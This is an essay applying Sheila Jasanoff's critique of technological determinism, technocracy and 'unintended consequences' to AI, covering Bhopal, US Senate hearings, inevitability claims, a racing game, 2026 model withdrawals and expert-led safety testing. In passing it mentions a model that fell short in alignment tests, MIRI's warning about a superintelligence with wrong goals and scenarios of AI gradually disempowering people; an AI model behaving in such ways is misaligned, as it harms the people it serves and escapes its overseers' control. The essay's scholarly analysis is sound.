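# Jasanoff's critique of technological determinism, technocracy and "unintended consequences", applied to AI

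## Jasanoff's argument about technology and democracy

Science and technology studies (STS) is the study of how science, technology and society shape one another. Sheila Jasanoff, a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, is one of the field's leading figures. According to Falling Walls' short biographical profile *Sheila Jasanoff*, she founded Harvard's STS program after serving as founding chair of Cornell's STS department, and won the 2022 Holberg Prize, a major award for the humanities and social sciences. Most of her work is about how democratic governments and courts use science.

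In *The Ethics of Invention*, Jasanoff (2016) asks how citizens might regain control over the technological systems to which they have delegated power. She argues that three common but flawed beliefs are responsible for much of the failure to think systematically about how to govern technology: that technology drives itself (technological determinism), that only experts can manage it (technocracy), and that nobody could have foreseen its harms (unintended consequences). She wrote before the present boom in artificial intelligence (AI), and other scholars have since applied the argument to AI, mostly one belief at a time.

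Jasanoff does not oppose technology. She calls it "foolish at best and dangerously innocent at worst" to deny the advantages of modern instruments and infrastructure, in a passage from the book quoted in *‘Invention’ looks at innovative tech* (Hughey, 2016).

### The three beliefs

*Socio-epistemological challenges of democratic innovation* (Goñi, 2019), a long review of the book, quotes Jasanoff's definitions and gives their page numbers in the book. Technological determinism is the theory that a technology has "an unstoppable momentum" from the time somebody invents it, and that society has to change to meet its demands (p. 14). Technocracy is the view that people manage and control inventions, but that only "those with specialist knowledge and skills" can do it well (p. 19). To speak of unintended consequences, Jasanoff writes, is to suggest that forethought about later failures is "neither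 possible nor needful" (p. 23).

FAS's *Book Review* (2016), a notice from the Federation of American Scientists, describes determinism as a "semi-conscious belief" that innovation is good in itself and that people should push its frontiers as far as possible. But the definition on page 14 concerns only technology's momentum, and a person can think a technology unstoppable and still dread it. On the third belief, about unintended consequences, Jasanoff accepts that inventions surprise people. Her examples include the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer for decades before anybody noticed. In an earlier essay on economic development, she used the phrase "unintended consequences" in its ordinary sense, for what happens when planners ignore history and power. In the 2016 book, she objects to the inference that because nobody intended a consequence, nobody could have thought about it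 beforehand or needed to.

The argument on pages 28 and 29 links technological determinism, technocracy and "unintended consequences". If machines follow their own logic and push society along a fixed path, nobody can choose another path, so little of moral consequence remains to debate. The remaining task is to make the technology work well. Technocrats conclude that experts have to rule, because engineering design and risk assessment look much too complicated for ordinary people. But the experts run systems so complex that they cannot foresee every threat, and everyone must live with the uncertainty. Goñi adds that when something goes wrong, the failure looks like a matter of statistical odds rather than the result of anyone's decision. Citizens who accept this reasoning are left with no decisions to make about technology and nobody to hold to account when it fails.

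A technological determinist denies that anybody steers technology, while a technocrat thinks that experts steer it fairly well, so nobody can consistently hold both beliefs at full strength. Yet Jasanoff writes on page 247 that determinism, technocracy and the idea of unintended consequences each suggest that technologies are "fundamentally unmanageable", which is hard to reconcile with her own definition of technocracy. The sentence makes better sense if "unmanageable" means unmanageable by politics. The three beliefs then work as fallback positions. Someone who stops arguing that a technology is inevitable can argue instead that the engineering is too difficult for citizens to judge and, after an accident, that nobody could have foreseen it. Each argument is a reason to refuse citizens a say. This reconstruction goes a little further than Jasanoff's wording.

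### Bhopal

The book's main case of technological disaster is the Bhopal gas leak, which Jasanoff had studied for more than twenty years. Jasanoff (2007) outlines the events in *Bhopal’s Trials of Knowledge and Ignorance*. Minutes after midnight on 3 December 1984, water in a storage tank set off a violent reaction in liquid methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India. The gas spread over some of the poorest parts of the city. Thousands of people died at once or within days, and hundreds of thousands more were injured. How the water got into the tank is still unknown. Union Carbide blamed sabotage, but official Indian reports never accepted that explanation.

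Responsibility for the factory was divided in the way Jasanoff describes when she traces such harms to the fact that "no single actor is ever in charge of the entire big picture" (p. 41). Some people had designed the factory and its faulty process, and others had allowed it to be built in a densely populated area. *Innovation's Dark Side* (2016), Robin Tatu's review of the book in ASEE Prism, reports Jasanoff's account that none of them was ever held accountable.

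In 1985 the Indian government made itself the sole legal representative of the Bhopal victims and took the case to the United States, where a federal judge ruled that it belonged in India. Lawyers for the victims then argued in India that a multinational should be held responsible as a single entity for its subsidiary's carelessness. Union Carbide replied that "there is no concept known to law as 'multinational corporation'". In 1989 the government settled for $470 million, which Tatu puts at 15 percent of the original demand. The settlement ended both the claims and the official inquiry into the facts.

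Unless the sabotage theory is right, nobody intended the leak, but somebody might have foreseen it. Sriramachari (2004), in *The Bhopal gas tragedy*, lists the suspected causes: prolonged storage of 42 tons of the chemical, a refrigeration system that was not running, and safety and neutralization equipment that failed. An inspector could have spotted at least the first two before the accident.

The dispute over treatment is an example of technocracy. Relief workers reported that the only drug that seemed to help survivors was sodium thiosulfate, a cyanide antidote. Government doctors denied that the gas could cause cyanide-like symptoms and forcibly stopped large-scale use of the drug. On page 72 of the book, Jasanoff contrasts the victims' "embodied, experiential knowledge" with the physicians' "speculative, unsupported claims", and thinks it reasonable that the victims should have been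 given more credence. The official view had little firm evidence but prevailed because its holders spoke in the name of objective science.

The medical record is more complicated. Sriramachari, a pathologist at the Indian Council of Medical Research who took part in the studies, describes a divided profession. The cherry-red colour of the victims' lungs pointed to cyanide, but early blood tests did not. Researchers therefore ran double-blind trials of thiosulfate, in which neither patients nor doctors knew who received the drug. They measured thiocyanate, the form in which the body gets rid of cyanide, in patients' urine. In the first trial, it rose by at least half in 10 of 16 patients given thiosulfate, compared with 3 of 14 given glucose. The sample was small, but patients' symptoms also eased, and the council later recommended the drug for widespread use. The Indian magazine Frontline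 suggests that the controversy may have wasted crucial days.

The survivors had the support of physicians and controlled evidence, and still lost. According to FMES Institute's *News and Notes* (2024), the authorities had shut a dispensary that gave out thiosulfate, seized its records and arrested its doctors. Those doctors went to court in July 1985, three months after the council had issued its guidelines on detoxification. In August the court urged the state government to follow the guidelines. The government asked the council for yet another clarification and did not restart the program. Jasanoff's contrast between victims and physicians is therefore too simple. The fuller account may support her argument better, because officials had the power to choose which experts counted and kept using it after the evidence contradicted their position.

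### Technology, law and consent

Jasanoff's view that the people of Bhopal should have had a say rests on the premise that technology "rules us as much as laws do". Anyone who crosses a street, drives a car or visits a doctor submits to arrangements that somebody else designed. Technological choices, she writes, "order society, distribute benefits and burdens, and channel power" (pages 242 and 243). Laws do these things too, and in a democracy they draw their authority from the consent of the people they bind. If technologies have similar effects, they need something comparable to that consent. In an interview about the book, Mother Jones' *Technological Innovation Doesn’t Have to Make Us Less Human*, Jasanoff compares putting a technology into place with putting a political leader into place. The version of the argument on page 238 is narrower and concerns prior consent when governments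 embark on projects that could cause great harm.

The analogy with law is easier to accept for a pesticide plant than for a mobile phone. People who lived across the street from the Bhopal plant had about as much choice about it as they had about a statute, but a shopper can decide not to buy a phone. An obvious reply to Jasanoff is therefore that people consent to technologies every day by buying and using them.

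She rejects that reply, and her first example is the Luddites, the British weavers who broke the new mechanical looms. Jasanoff thinks that using their name as a byword for hatred of progress misses the point. In her view, the loom brought a new way of living, and somebody needed to think through what that would mean for people tied to the old one. In *The Dangerous Appeal of Tech*, Jasanoff (2021) later extended the story to the effect of the Industrial Revolution's inventions on Bengal's textile industry.

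Her modern parallel is the farmers and activists who ripped up experimental plots of genetically modified crops. Many scientists and policymakers saw only Luddism in this. But farmers who save seed each year, as their grandparents did, experience it as a form of control when a crop is made sterile in the next season. Defenders of the crops point out that 300 million Americans have accepted them. Jasanoff answers that this proves little until one knows whether Americans accepted the crops after vigorous debate and with knowledge of the problems, or because they did not know about the problems and nobody gave them time to think.

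Jasanoff says in the interview that industrial farming may be better or worse than what it replaces. Her complaint is that people did not get to debate it, and she does not claim that an informed public would side with the protesters. Britain did hold such a debate. Joyner's (2016) *Times Higher Education* review of her book, also titled *The Ethics of Invention*, recounts that a wide public consultation called "GM Nation?" ran from 2001 to 2003. It found that many people opposed the crops and few wanted them, which was not the result Tony Blair's government had hoped for. The British response does not prove that Americans would have refused the crops if asked, but it suggests that their silence is weak evidence of agreement.

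Jasanoff's standard is demanding. Few voters deliberate over most of the laws they live under, so much ordinary legislation would fail a strict test of informed debate. The standard is most useful against the argument that an absence of protest amounts to a mandate.

### Winner's precedent and Jasanoff's additions

Nearly all the parts of Jasanoff's argument appeared almost forty years earlier in *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977), in which the political theorist Langdon Winner traced the idea of technology out of control through modern political thought. One chapter covers technological determinism and technological "drift", the latter under the heading "Uncertainty and Unintention". Another covers technocracy, and the last has sections on technology as legislation and on Luddism. To explain why determinism persuades, Winner wrote that people took the disruptions of technology as inevitable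 "simply because no one bothered to ask whether there were other possibilities".

Jasanoff's contribution looks mostly institutional compared with Winner's. Winner came to the subject through political theory and the student politics of 1960s Berkeley. Jasanoff has a background in law, and she follows particular technologies through courts, regulators and ethics committees, asking who could object and whether anyone had to listen. She also compares countries. She writes that Germans have tended to argue about technology in terms of duties and Americans in terms of costs and benefits (pp. 252–253), and Joyner notes that the United States and Europe now permit quite different things in crop genetics and human reproduction. These differences count against determinism, because if a technology determined how it was governed, similar societies with the same technology should have ended up with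 similar rules. A determinist could still reply that the rules will converge later.

Another addition is the sociotechnical imaginary, Jasanoff's term for a shared, institutionally backed vision of a desirable future reached through science and technology. She led a cross-national research project on the concept from 2007, according to the CV on the Harvard STS Program's site. An imaginary concerns what people want, whereas the three beliefs concern what people think they can control, but the two can reinforce each other. Once ministries, firms and schools have organized themselves around one picture of progress, other futures come to seem unrealistic as well as undesirable. Jasanoff worries about whose picture it is, and on page 257 she doubts that the futures the rich envision should take precedence over those the poor imagine.

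### What the book proposes

Joyner, an emeritus professor of chemistry, admires the case histories but finds Jasanoff "less persuasive on how to do better". He counts three proposals: wiser anticipation, a shift in the balance of ownership from individuals toward society, and more responsibility, public and private. He also suspects she is too optimistic in saying that technology is more open to ethical and political oversight than people imagine. Among other reviewers, Tatu found "no specific prescriptions for action", and Goñi, who is sympathetic, writes that she describes the problem in rich detail without offering a clear way out.

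She is more specific about what falls short. Research ethics committees drift into ticking boxes and leave moral questions to a small group of professionals (pp. 232–237). Technology assessment depends on political favour; the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, lasted from 1972 to 1995. Public consultations lose their force when the public gives an unwelcome answer. She writes that none of these can replace "the kind of constitutional convention" that the bargain with technology demands (p. 266). Such a settlement would have to answer questions including who should assess risks and benefits, by whose criteria, in consultation with which affected groups, and with what remedies if the decision proves wrong (p. 249). She wants people to have equal rights to anticipate the future, and she had earlier proposed "technologies of humility", decision methods that start from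 the limits of prediction. Goñi thinks those are a good start and asks what the "technologies of democracy" would be, meaning the techniques for running a fair and committed public discussion.

Jasanoff can be right about determinism without offering a remedy, because the belief is false if people have in fact steered technologies. Technocracy is harder to dismiss without a remedy, because technocrats claim that there is no workable alternative to rule by experts. A list of good questions for a constitutional convention does not yet provide one.

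## Technological determinism and the claim that AI is inevitable

Technological determinism usually enters debates about AI as an inevitability claim, a statement that some AI development will happen whatever governments or publics decide. Such claims predate computers. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) discuss the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration". Adams expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that a technological "singularity", a machine-driven transformation of humanity, was bound to come, though he was less sure of the technical route to it. Ten years later he argued that superintelligent machines would give their owners such an advantage that people would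 stop at nothing to build them first.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Adams's curve rises regardless of what anyone wants, while Vinge's later argument depends on rivalry. People who call AI inevitable today may have either idea in mind, or a third. Some mean that AI has a momentum of its own that no decision can hold back. Others mean that competition makes restraint futile, because if one company or country stopped, its rivals would carry on. Still others mean that AI's social effects are fixed, so that once the systems exist, mass unemployment or universal abundance will follow.

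Jasanoff's definition of determinism covers both momentum and fixed effects, so this division is not hers. ASEE Prism quotes her reply to determinism, that technology is "neither self-propelling nor value free". Someone who argues from competition can fully agree, because on this view people develop the technology and continue because they fear each other. Her critique applies to the argument from competition only where its supporters treat the competition as a fact of nature and forget that people set its rules.

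A modest version of the idea of momentum is hard to deny. Allan Dafoe, who wrote his thesis on technological determinism and later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described it in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He said that the money already spent on a large system gives it inertia. Americans who built spread-out cities around the car, for example, now find it hard to create dense ones for pedestrians. Jasanoff makes a related point in her 2021 article. She contrasts American subsidies to vaccine makers with alleged decades of underinvestment in elder care, and treats the subsidies as an example of the sunk cost fallacy.

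AI policy may be acquiring this kind of inertia. Bareis and Katzenbach, cited in *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), studied policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They think such talk creates a "lock-in", because investors expect returns and the public expects governments to keep their promises. This momentum comes from budgets and promises, which people can revise, though not easily.

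### Inevitability in the US Senate

Inevitability claims matter most when lawmakers act on them. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted short passages, mostly about three lines long, into themes, and three recurred: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies serve the nation's values and interests by building it.

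William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker NVIDIA, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush with few law enforcers.

Leach concludes that senators took up the idea that AI is inevitable from industry witnesses, but the evidence for this is thin. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get it from Dally's testimony. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appeared at the first hearing, but Leach accepts that he never explicitly called AI inevitable. Leach finds the assumption in the choice Altman offered between releasing AI gradually and building a very powerful system in secret and then "dropping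 it on the world all at once". Leach also does not report how often each theme came up or who raised it first.

Its figures for the witnesses also conflict. Leach says in one place that 10 of 16 participants came from industry, and in another that 21 people testified. The appendix lists 21 names, with only eight under the technology industry alone and five more under a mixed or former industry label. One of those five is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. Industry was well represented, but Leach's statement that participants "overwhelmingly" came from it holds only if people like Bengio count as industry voices, and even then the share is 13 of 21.

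The hearings are better evidence of how a senator can use an inevitability claim. Blumenthal knew that experts had asked for a pause, and he set that option aside by predicting events that he had some power to influence as a legislator. His stated reason, though, was competition and the absence of law. He compared the situation to a gold rush without sheriffs, which is a problem legislatures exist to address, so the comparison supports regulation at least as well as it supports his prediction.

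Dally's genie metaphor refers to published knowledge. He pointed out that AI algorithms are available to everyone and that software crosses borders at the press of a button. He is largely right about existing methods, because nobody can unpublish an algorithm. But training the next, larger model also takes a great deal of money and many chips, which companies such as his sell, so whether anyone will do it is a separate question.

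Leach also notes that industry witnesses contradicted themselves by describing AI as unstoppable and yet so delicate that anything beyond light regulation might stall it. They could reply that AI is inevitable worldwide but fragile in any one country, and Dally did want to preserve the American lead. But this would mean giving up the idea that AI has its own momentum and relying instead on rivalry between states.

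### Forecasts, warnings and determinism

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) closely reads two essays about the future that heads of AI companies published in the autumn of 2024: Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Barkett treats both as sociotechnical imaginaries in Jasanoff's sense, and notes that companies, unlike states, answer to no electorate for the visions they promote.

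Barkett reads both men as presenting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of task, as the next stage of history. Altman moves from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to an Intelligence Age, and writes of the "path" that leads there. Barkett remarks that a path exists before anybody decides to walk it. Altman's three-word summary, "deep learning worked", leaves out the rival research programs and the enormous investments. Futures in which AI develops more slowly or other institutions lead the work "simply do not appear", and neither man argues against them.

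The case is stronger for Altman than for Amodei. When Amodei writes "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", he is describing humanity's drift toward democracy and the rule of law, not AI. Even Altman says that "human will" paves his path, along with computing power and energy. Barkett acknowledges that the method cannot show whether readers believed any of it, and grants that talk of inevitability may partly serve to hold up a company's valuation. The essays don't discuss alternatives, which is a fault in public writing by powerful people, though a milder one than telling readers that no alternatives exist.

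Oldenburg and Papyshev extend the charge of determinism to the industry's critics. They compare one text from each of three camps: *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to destroy humanity if anyone builds it with present methods; *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the investor Marc Andreessen; and *Research Philosophy* (2022) by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on the harms AI does to marginalised groups. They examine each text for its vision of the future, its picture of society, its view of science and the room it leaves for human agency, and they find determinism in all three. The future is catastrophe in MIRI's text, prosperity through markets in Andreessen's and deepening inequality in DAIR's.

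The determinist label fits MIRI, DAIR and Andreessen badly. MIRI forecasts disaster unless governments halt development, and it asks them to build an international "off switch", which would be pointless if it thought AI was unstoppable. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves summarize MIRI as seeing AI on a path to catastrophe "unless urgent, drastic intervention is undertaken". Such a conditional forecast is no more determinist than a doctor's warning about an untreated infection. DAIR defends the right to refuse to build a technology, so the label doesn't fit it any better. Andreessen comes closest, because he allows only one route to prosperity, yet he spends much of his manifesto attacking regulators, whom he would have no reason to fear if progress were unstoppable.

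Oldenburg and Papyshev make a sounder complaint when they say that each text offers one remedy and treats everything else as failure. At one point they write "deterministic (or dogmatic)", and "dogmatic" is the better word. They are also right that MIRI regards something as fixed, namely what a superintelligence with the wrong goals would do to people once it existed. But that is a prediction about how a machine would behave. Histories of looms and crops cannot settle it, so Jasanoff's critique is little help in judging whether it is true.

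Predictions about society are more vulnerable to Jasanoff's critique. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines two scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", one by Kasirzadeh and one by Kulveit and colleagues, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over their roles. Jedlička objects that the feedback in these scenarios runs only one way. Each harm makes the next one worse, and society slides toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". People who see their jobs or rights disappearing tend to organise, and their resistance can slow or redirect a technology.

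That specific omission is the kind Jasanoff would look for, but it does not make the scenarios wrong. Kulveit and colleagues write of "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", and extrapolating current trends can be a way to warn people, as it is in MIRI's forecast. Resistance can also fail, as the Luddites' did.

### The argument from competition

Opponents of determinism often say that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Dafoe replies that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". If one group uses a new technology to gain an advantage, the others must adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. People make choices at every step, but the result may be one that few of them wanted.

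Many STS scholars would answer with detailed histories. MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) collected studies of production, domestic life, reproduction and the military in *The social shaping of technology* to show that social context fundamentally affects technology. Dafoe does not dispute such findings, but he thinks methods suited to following particular decisions cannot explain patterns that persist over decades, such as the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Critics also say talk of inevitability deprives citizens of agency. Dafoe replies that "a naive model of what's possible" serves reformers badly, and that they should put their effort where the system will not fully counteract it.

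Dafoe recalls that when he began a PhD at Cornell, his department told him that no serious person defended technological determinism. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) now defend it in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for their company Mechanize, which wants to automate whole jobs. They write that, at least to a first approximation, "the future course of civilization has already been fixed". They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and say that barriers can only delay the water.

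They make all three inevitability claims. As evidence of momentum, they cite simultaneous inventions. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. They add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency and bureaucracies. On competition, they argue that any nation that declines to adopt AI "will quickly fall far behind the rest of the world". On social effects, they expect machines to take over virtually all human jobs.

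Simultaneous invention is good evidence that the conditions for an invention were in place. But Hall and Héroult drew on the same chemistry, and Bell and Gray lived under the same patent system, so neither pair shows what a society with different priorities would have done. The Aztecs are a better test, but the result is mixed, since they had neither iron tools nor wheeled transport. Even if somebody was bound to make an invention, societies may still restrict it or use it quite differently, as Jasanoff's comparison of genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States illustrates.

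Barnett and colleagues anticipate examples like this. They say countries can do without nuclear power because coal and gas can replace it. For them, the real test is a technology with no substitute, and they choose nuclear weapons, which they say many countries built despite international efforts to limit them. That is an odd choice, because nine countries have nuclear weapons, while others that could build them, such as Germany and Japan, have done without them for eighty years. Treaties, inspections and an ally's protection made that easier, so states did a good deal to limit who has the weapons, although they did not abolish them.

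The essay concedes that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". This is a bigger concession than the essay seems to acknowledge, because governments are mostly arguing about how fast AI arrives and under what rules. The essay then calls full automation desirable, says that people should hasten it, and closes by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. In a rebuttal, the Cosmos Institute objects that the essay uses inevitability to excuse people who choose to speed up harmful technologies. That is a fair criticism of how the argument is used, but it does not show that any one company's restraint would do any good.

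This example uses invented numbers to show why restraint might do no good and what could change that. Two AI developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or race. Each cell lists what A gets, then what B gets.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A by one point whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. A developer in this position can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

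If a government takes 2 points from any developer who races, a developer who races alone gets 2, which is less than the 3 it would get if both held back. A developer who races against a racing rival gets 0, which is less than the 1 it would get by holding back. Holding back is now the better choice whatever the other developer does. The technology has not changed, so the race must have resulted from the rules.

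Someone must be able to enforce the new rule, though. If the government catches only half of those who race, the average penalty falls to 1 and racing scores the same as holding back. One government can inspect and fine two companies on its own territory. No authority can do this to the United States and China, so they would need an agreement that lets each check the other's compliance. Developers' beliefs also affect whether a penalty works. Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society feel pressure to get there first. If a developer believes that winning alone is worth 40 points rather than 4, a penalty of 2 will not deter it. The example also assumes that both sides would rather hold back together than race together. Barnett and colleagues, who want full automation soon, would presumably deny this.

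### Two models held back in 2026

A case from 2026 shows restraint in practice. On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned nineteen days later, on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This conflicts with a strict version of the argument from competition, on which a government should not restrict one of its own leading companies while foreign rivals carry on.

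OpenAI, too, held back a model, dropping the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz records in the newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

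Both cases show that the people in charge can decide against releasing a model, even in a fast-moving market, but neither shows that development stopped. The Commerce Department took finished models out of use for less than three weeks, and OpenAI had a replacement on sale within about two months of the news. Barnett and colleagues could call both episodes barriers in the stream. A long halt to the training of new models that disadvantaged whoever agreed to it would be a better test of their view, and neither event came close to that.

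## Technocracy and expert-led AI safety governance

Before anyone can hold back an AI model, as the US government and OpenAI both did in 2026, someone has to judge which models are unfit for release. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, thinks industry insiders should do this. In 2023 he told an interviewer that "there's no way a nonindustry person can understand what is possible". In *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens’ assemblies can help*, Stilgoe (2024) quotes this remark and replies that if AI is the next industrial revolution, as Schmidt believes, it is too important to leave to technology companies. Schmidt's view is a narrow form of technocracy, the second of the three beliefs Jasanoff criticizes, because he trusts only industry specialists.

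### Value judgements inside technical ones

When experts control frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, a small group usually decides which dangers matter, builds tests for them, interprets the results and advises on release. Each step takes technical skill but also includes a choice that technical skill cannot settle.

Experts who govern AI safety first decide which harms count. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from a broad definition, in which AI safety covers any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that much of the field uses a narrower one, centred on catastrophes that future systems might cause. Under the narrower definition, a model that could help attackers shut down a power grid is a safety problem, but one that rejects loan applicants because of their race may not be. Experiments cannot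 establish which of these problems testers should spend their time on.

Testers then have to turn a danger into something they can measure. Hacking skill is fairly easy to score, because an attack on a practice system either works or fails. It is much harder to score whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier. Testers who favour clean measurements will tend to overlook loneliness, even if nobody decided that it matters less.

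Interpreting the results means deciding how much evidence of danger is enough. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous model and *D* the harm from holding back a harmless one. Holding the model back is the better choice when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *D* / (*D* + *H*). Suppose the test results imply that *p* is 10 percent. An official who thinks a dangerous release is four times as harmful as a needless delay should hold back only models above 20 percent, and so should release this one. A colleague who accepts the same test results but thinks a dangerous release is 49 times as harmful should hold back any model above 2 percent, including this one. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued more generally in 1953 that how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis depends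 on how bad a mistake would be.

Experts who advise on whether to release an AI model are also judging who should bear the risk. The developer earns the revenue, while much of the damage from a cyberattack could fall on a hospital that never bought the product.

### The critics of 2023 and 2024

Critics began to press these points when governments turned to AI safety researchers for advice. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published a short article, *AI safety on whose terms?*, in *Science* in July 2023, as Britain was putting £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce and planning an AI safety summit. They observed that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They argued that AI safety's technical agenda could not answer critical questions,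 and called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies the people and institutions around a system as well as the system itself.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trace AI safety experts to an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The community grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and out of longtermism and the study of threats to human survival. They examine four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might meet the ideas in a reading group, follow them on the forums and end up building language models at a company, all within the same community. Money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried helped the community grow in 2022, until his exchange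 went bankrupt.

How far outsiders should defer to experts depends partly on how those experts came to their views. A hundred experts who learned the subject through the same forums and funders provide less independent confirmation than a hundred who reached the same view separately. A forecast's origins do not show that it is wrong, however, and people from one small movement can be the first to notice a real danger.

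The institutions have changed since then. Britain's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and, in 2025, the AI Security Institute. The United States also set up an AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. AI safety research may still be inward-looking. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built an intellectual ecosystem outside academia and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. In Washington, however, intelligence officials now have much of the authority that critics feared safety researchers would get. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* includes the complaint that the government's new testing framework, judging by leaks, seems to neglect many of the core concerns about AI safety. The charge that a closed circle makes the decisions still has force, but in Washington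 it now applies to intelligence officials.

The US institute did try to involve outsiders, through a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups. In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) made the consortium one of two case studies of how social research reaches government, alongside the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative. They conclude that influence depends on building relationships among academics, officials and practitioners, who meet on uneven terms, and that "translating" findings into simpler language for policymakers, as researchers are often told to do, is not enough. They recommend existing government routes for bringing researchers into policymaking, which academics may not know about. Two cases cannot show how common the difficulty is. If the finding holds more widely, membership of a consortium gives a scholar little influence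 without the time and contacts to use it. A consortium of this kind also mostly adds more kinds of expert, and still leaves out the lay public.

### Acceptable risk in the European Union

In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) used Jasanoff's concept of the sociotechnical imaginary in a close reading of European Union (EU) texts on AI: ethics guidelines written by an EU expert group in 2019, the binding AI Act passed in 2024, and the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models issued in 2025. They coded passages on eight dimensions, including the future each text promises, the risks it names and the people it makes responsible.

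Their most telling finding is that companies that sign the Code decide how much danger is tolerable, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office. These companies write their own safety frameworks and define the "systemic risk acceptance criteria" that a model must meet before they deploy it. They also record their tests in a report on each model and keep it up to date. Oleart and Flores Moleón argue that this approach treats a model as trustworthy if its maker can describe, measure and audit it, and leaves out public deliberation. The 2019 guidelines had given citizens a role and warned that no ethics code could replace ethical reasoning.

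The acceptance criteria are strong evidence for the critique, because how much risk the public should bear is the least technical question in the process. Other parts of the argument are weaker. The AI Act bans some uses of AI, and the European Parliament and national governments chose those bans through ordinary politics. A reading of three documents also cannot show how strictly the AI Office checks the criteria that companies write. The 2019 guidelines are an awkward model of democracy, since an appointed group that included industry representatives wrote them. Oleart and Flores Moleón themselves note that critics dismissed the guidelines as "ethics washing".

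### Seven questions for the US testing framework

Jasanoff accepts that experts can make some decisions alone. In a Harvard Magazine interview, Farrar's *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist* (2026), she says that people may be satisfied if a close-knit scientific community settles questions about a new subatomic particle. On infectious disease, they may want more lay involvement, longer deliberation and more openness. She offers seven questions for finding the right balance between an experts-only process and a citizen referendum. She does not apply them to AI testing, but the US framework for examining models before release is a good case for them.

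President Trump ordered the framework on June 2, 2026. Under it, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, makes the final decision on which models count, rather than a civilian regulator. Officials finished the framework in August, discussed it with leading AI companies and declined to publish it. It is not classified, but an official quoted by The Next Web said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

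| Jasanoff's question, shortened | What the public can find out |
|---|---|
| Who set the experts' questions? | The president, whose order asks about models' "advanced cyber capabilities" |
| Who claims to be an expert? | Partly known: agencies led by the NSA design the tests, but the public does not know who carries out the reviews |
| On what authority? | An executive order |
| Using what evidence? | No public answer: the government classifies the benchmarks and the threshold |
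| Under what oversight or criticism? | No public answer |
| With what openings for opposing views? | Partly known: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft |
| How do they settle disagreements? | No public answer |

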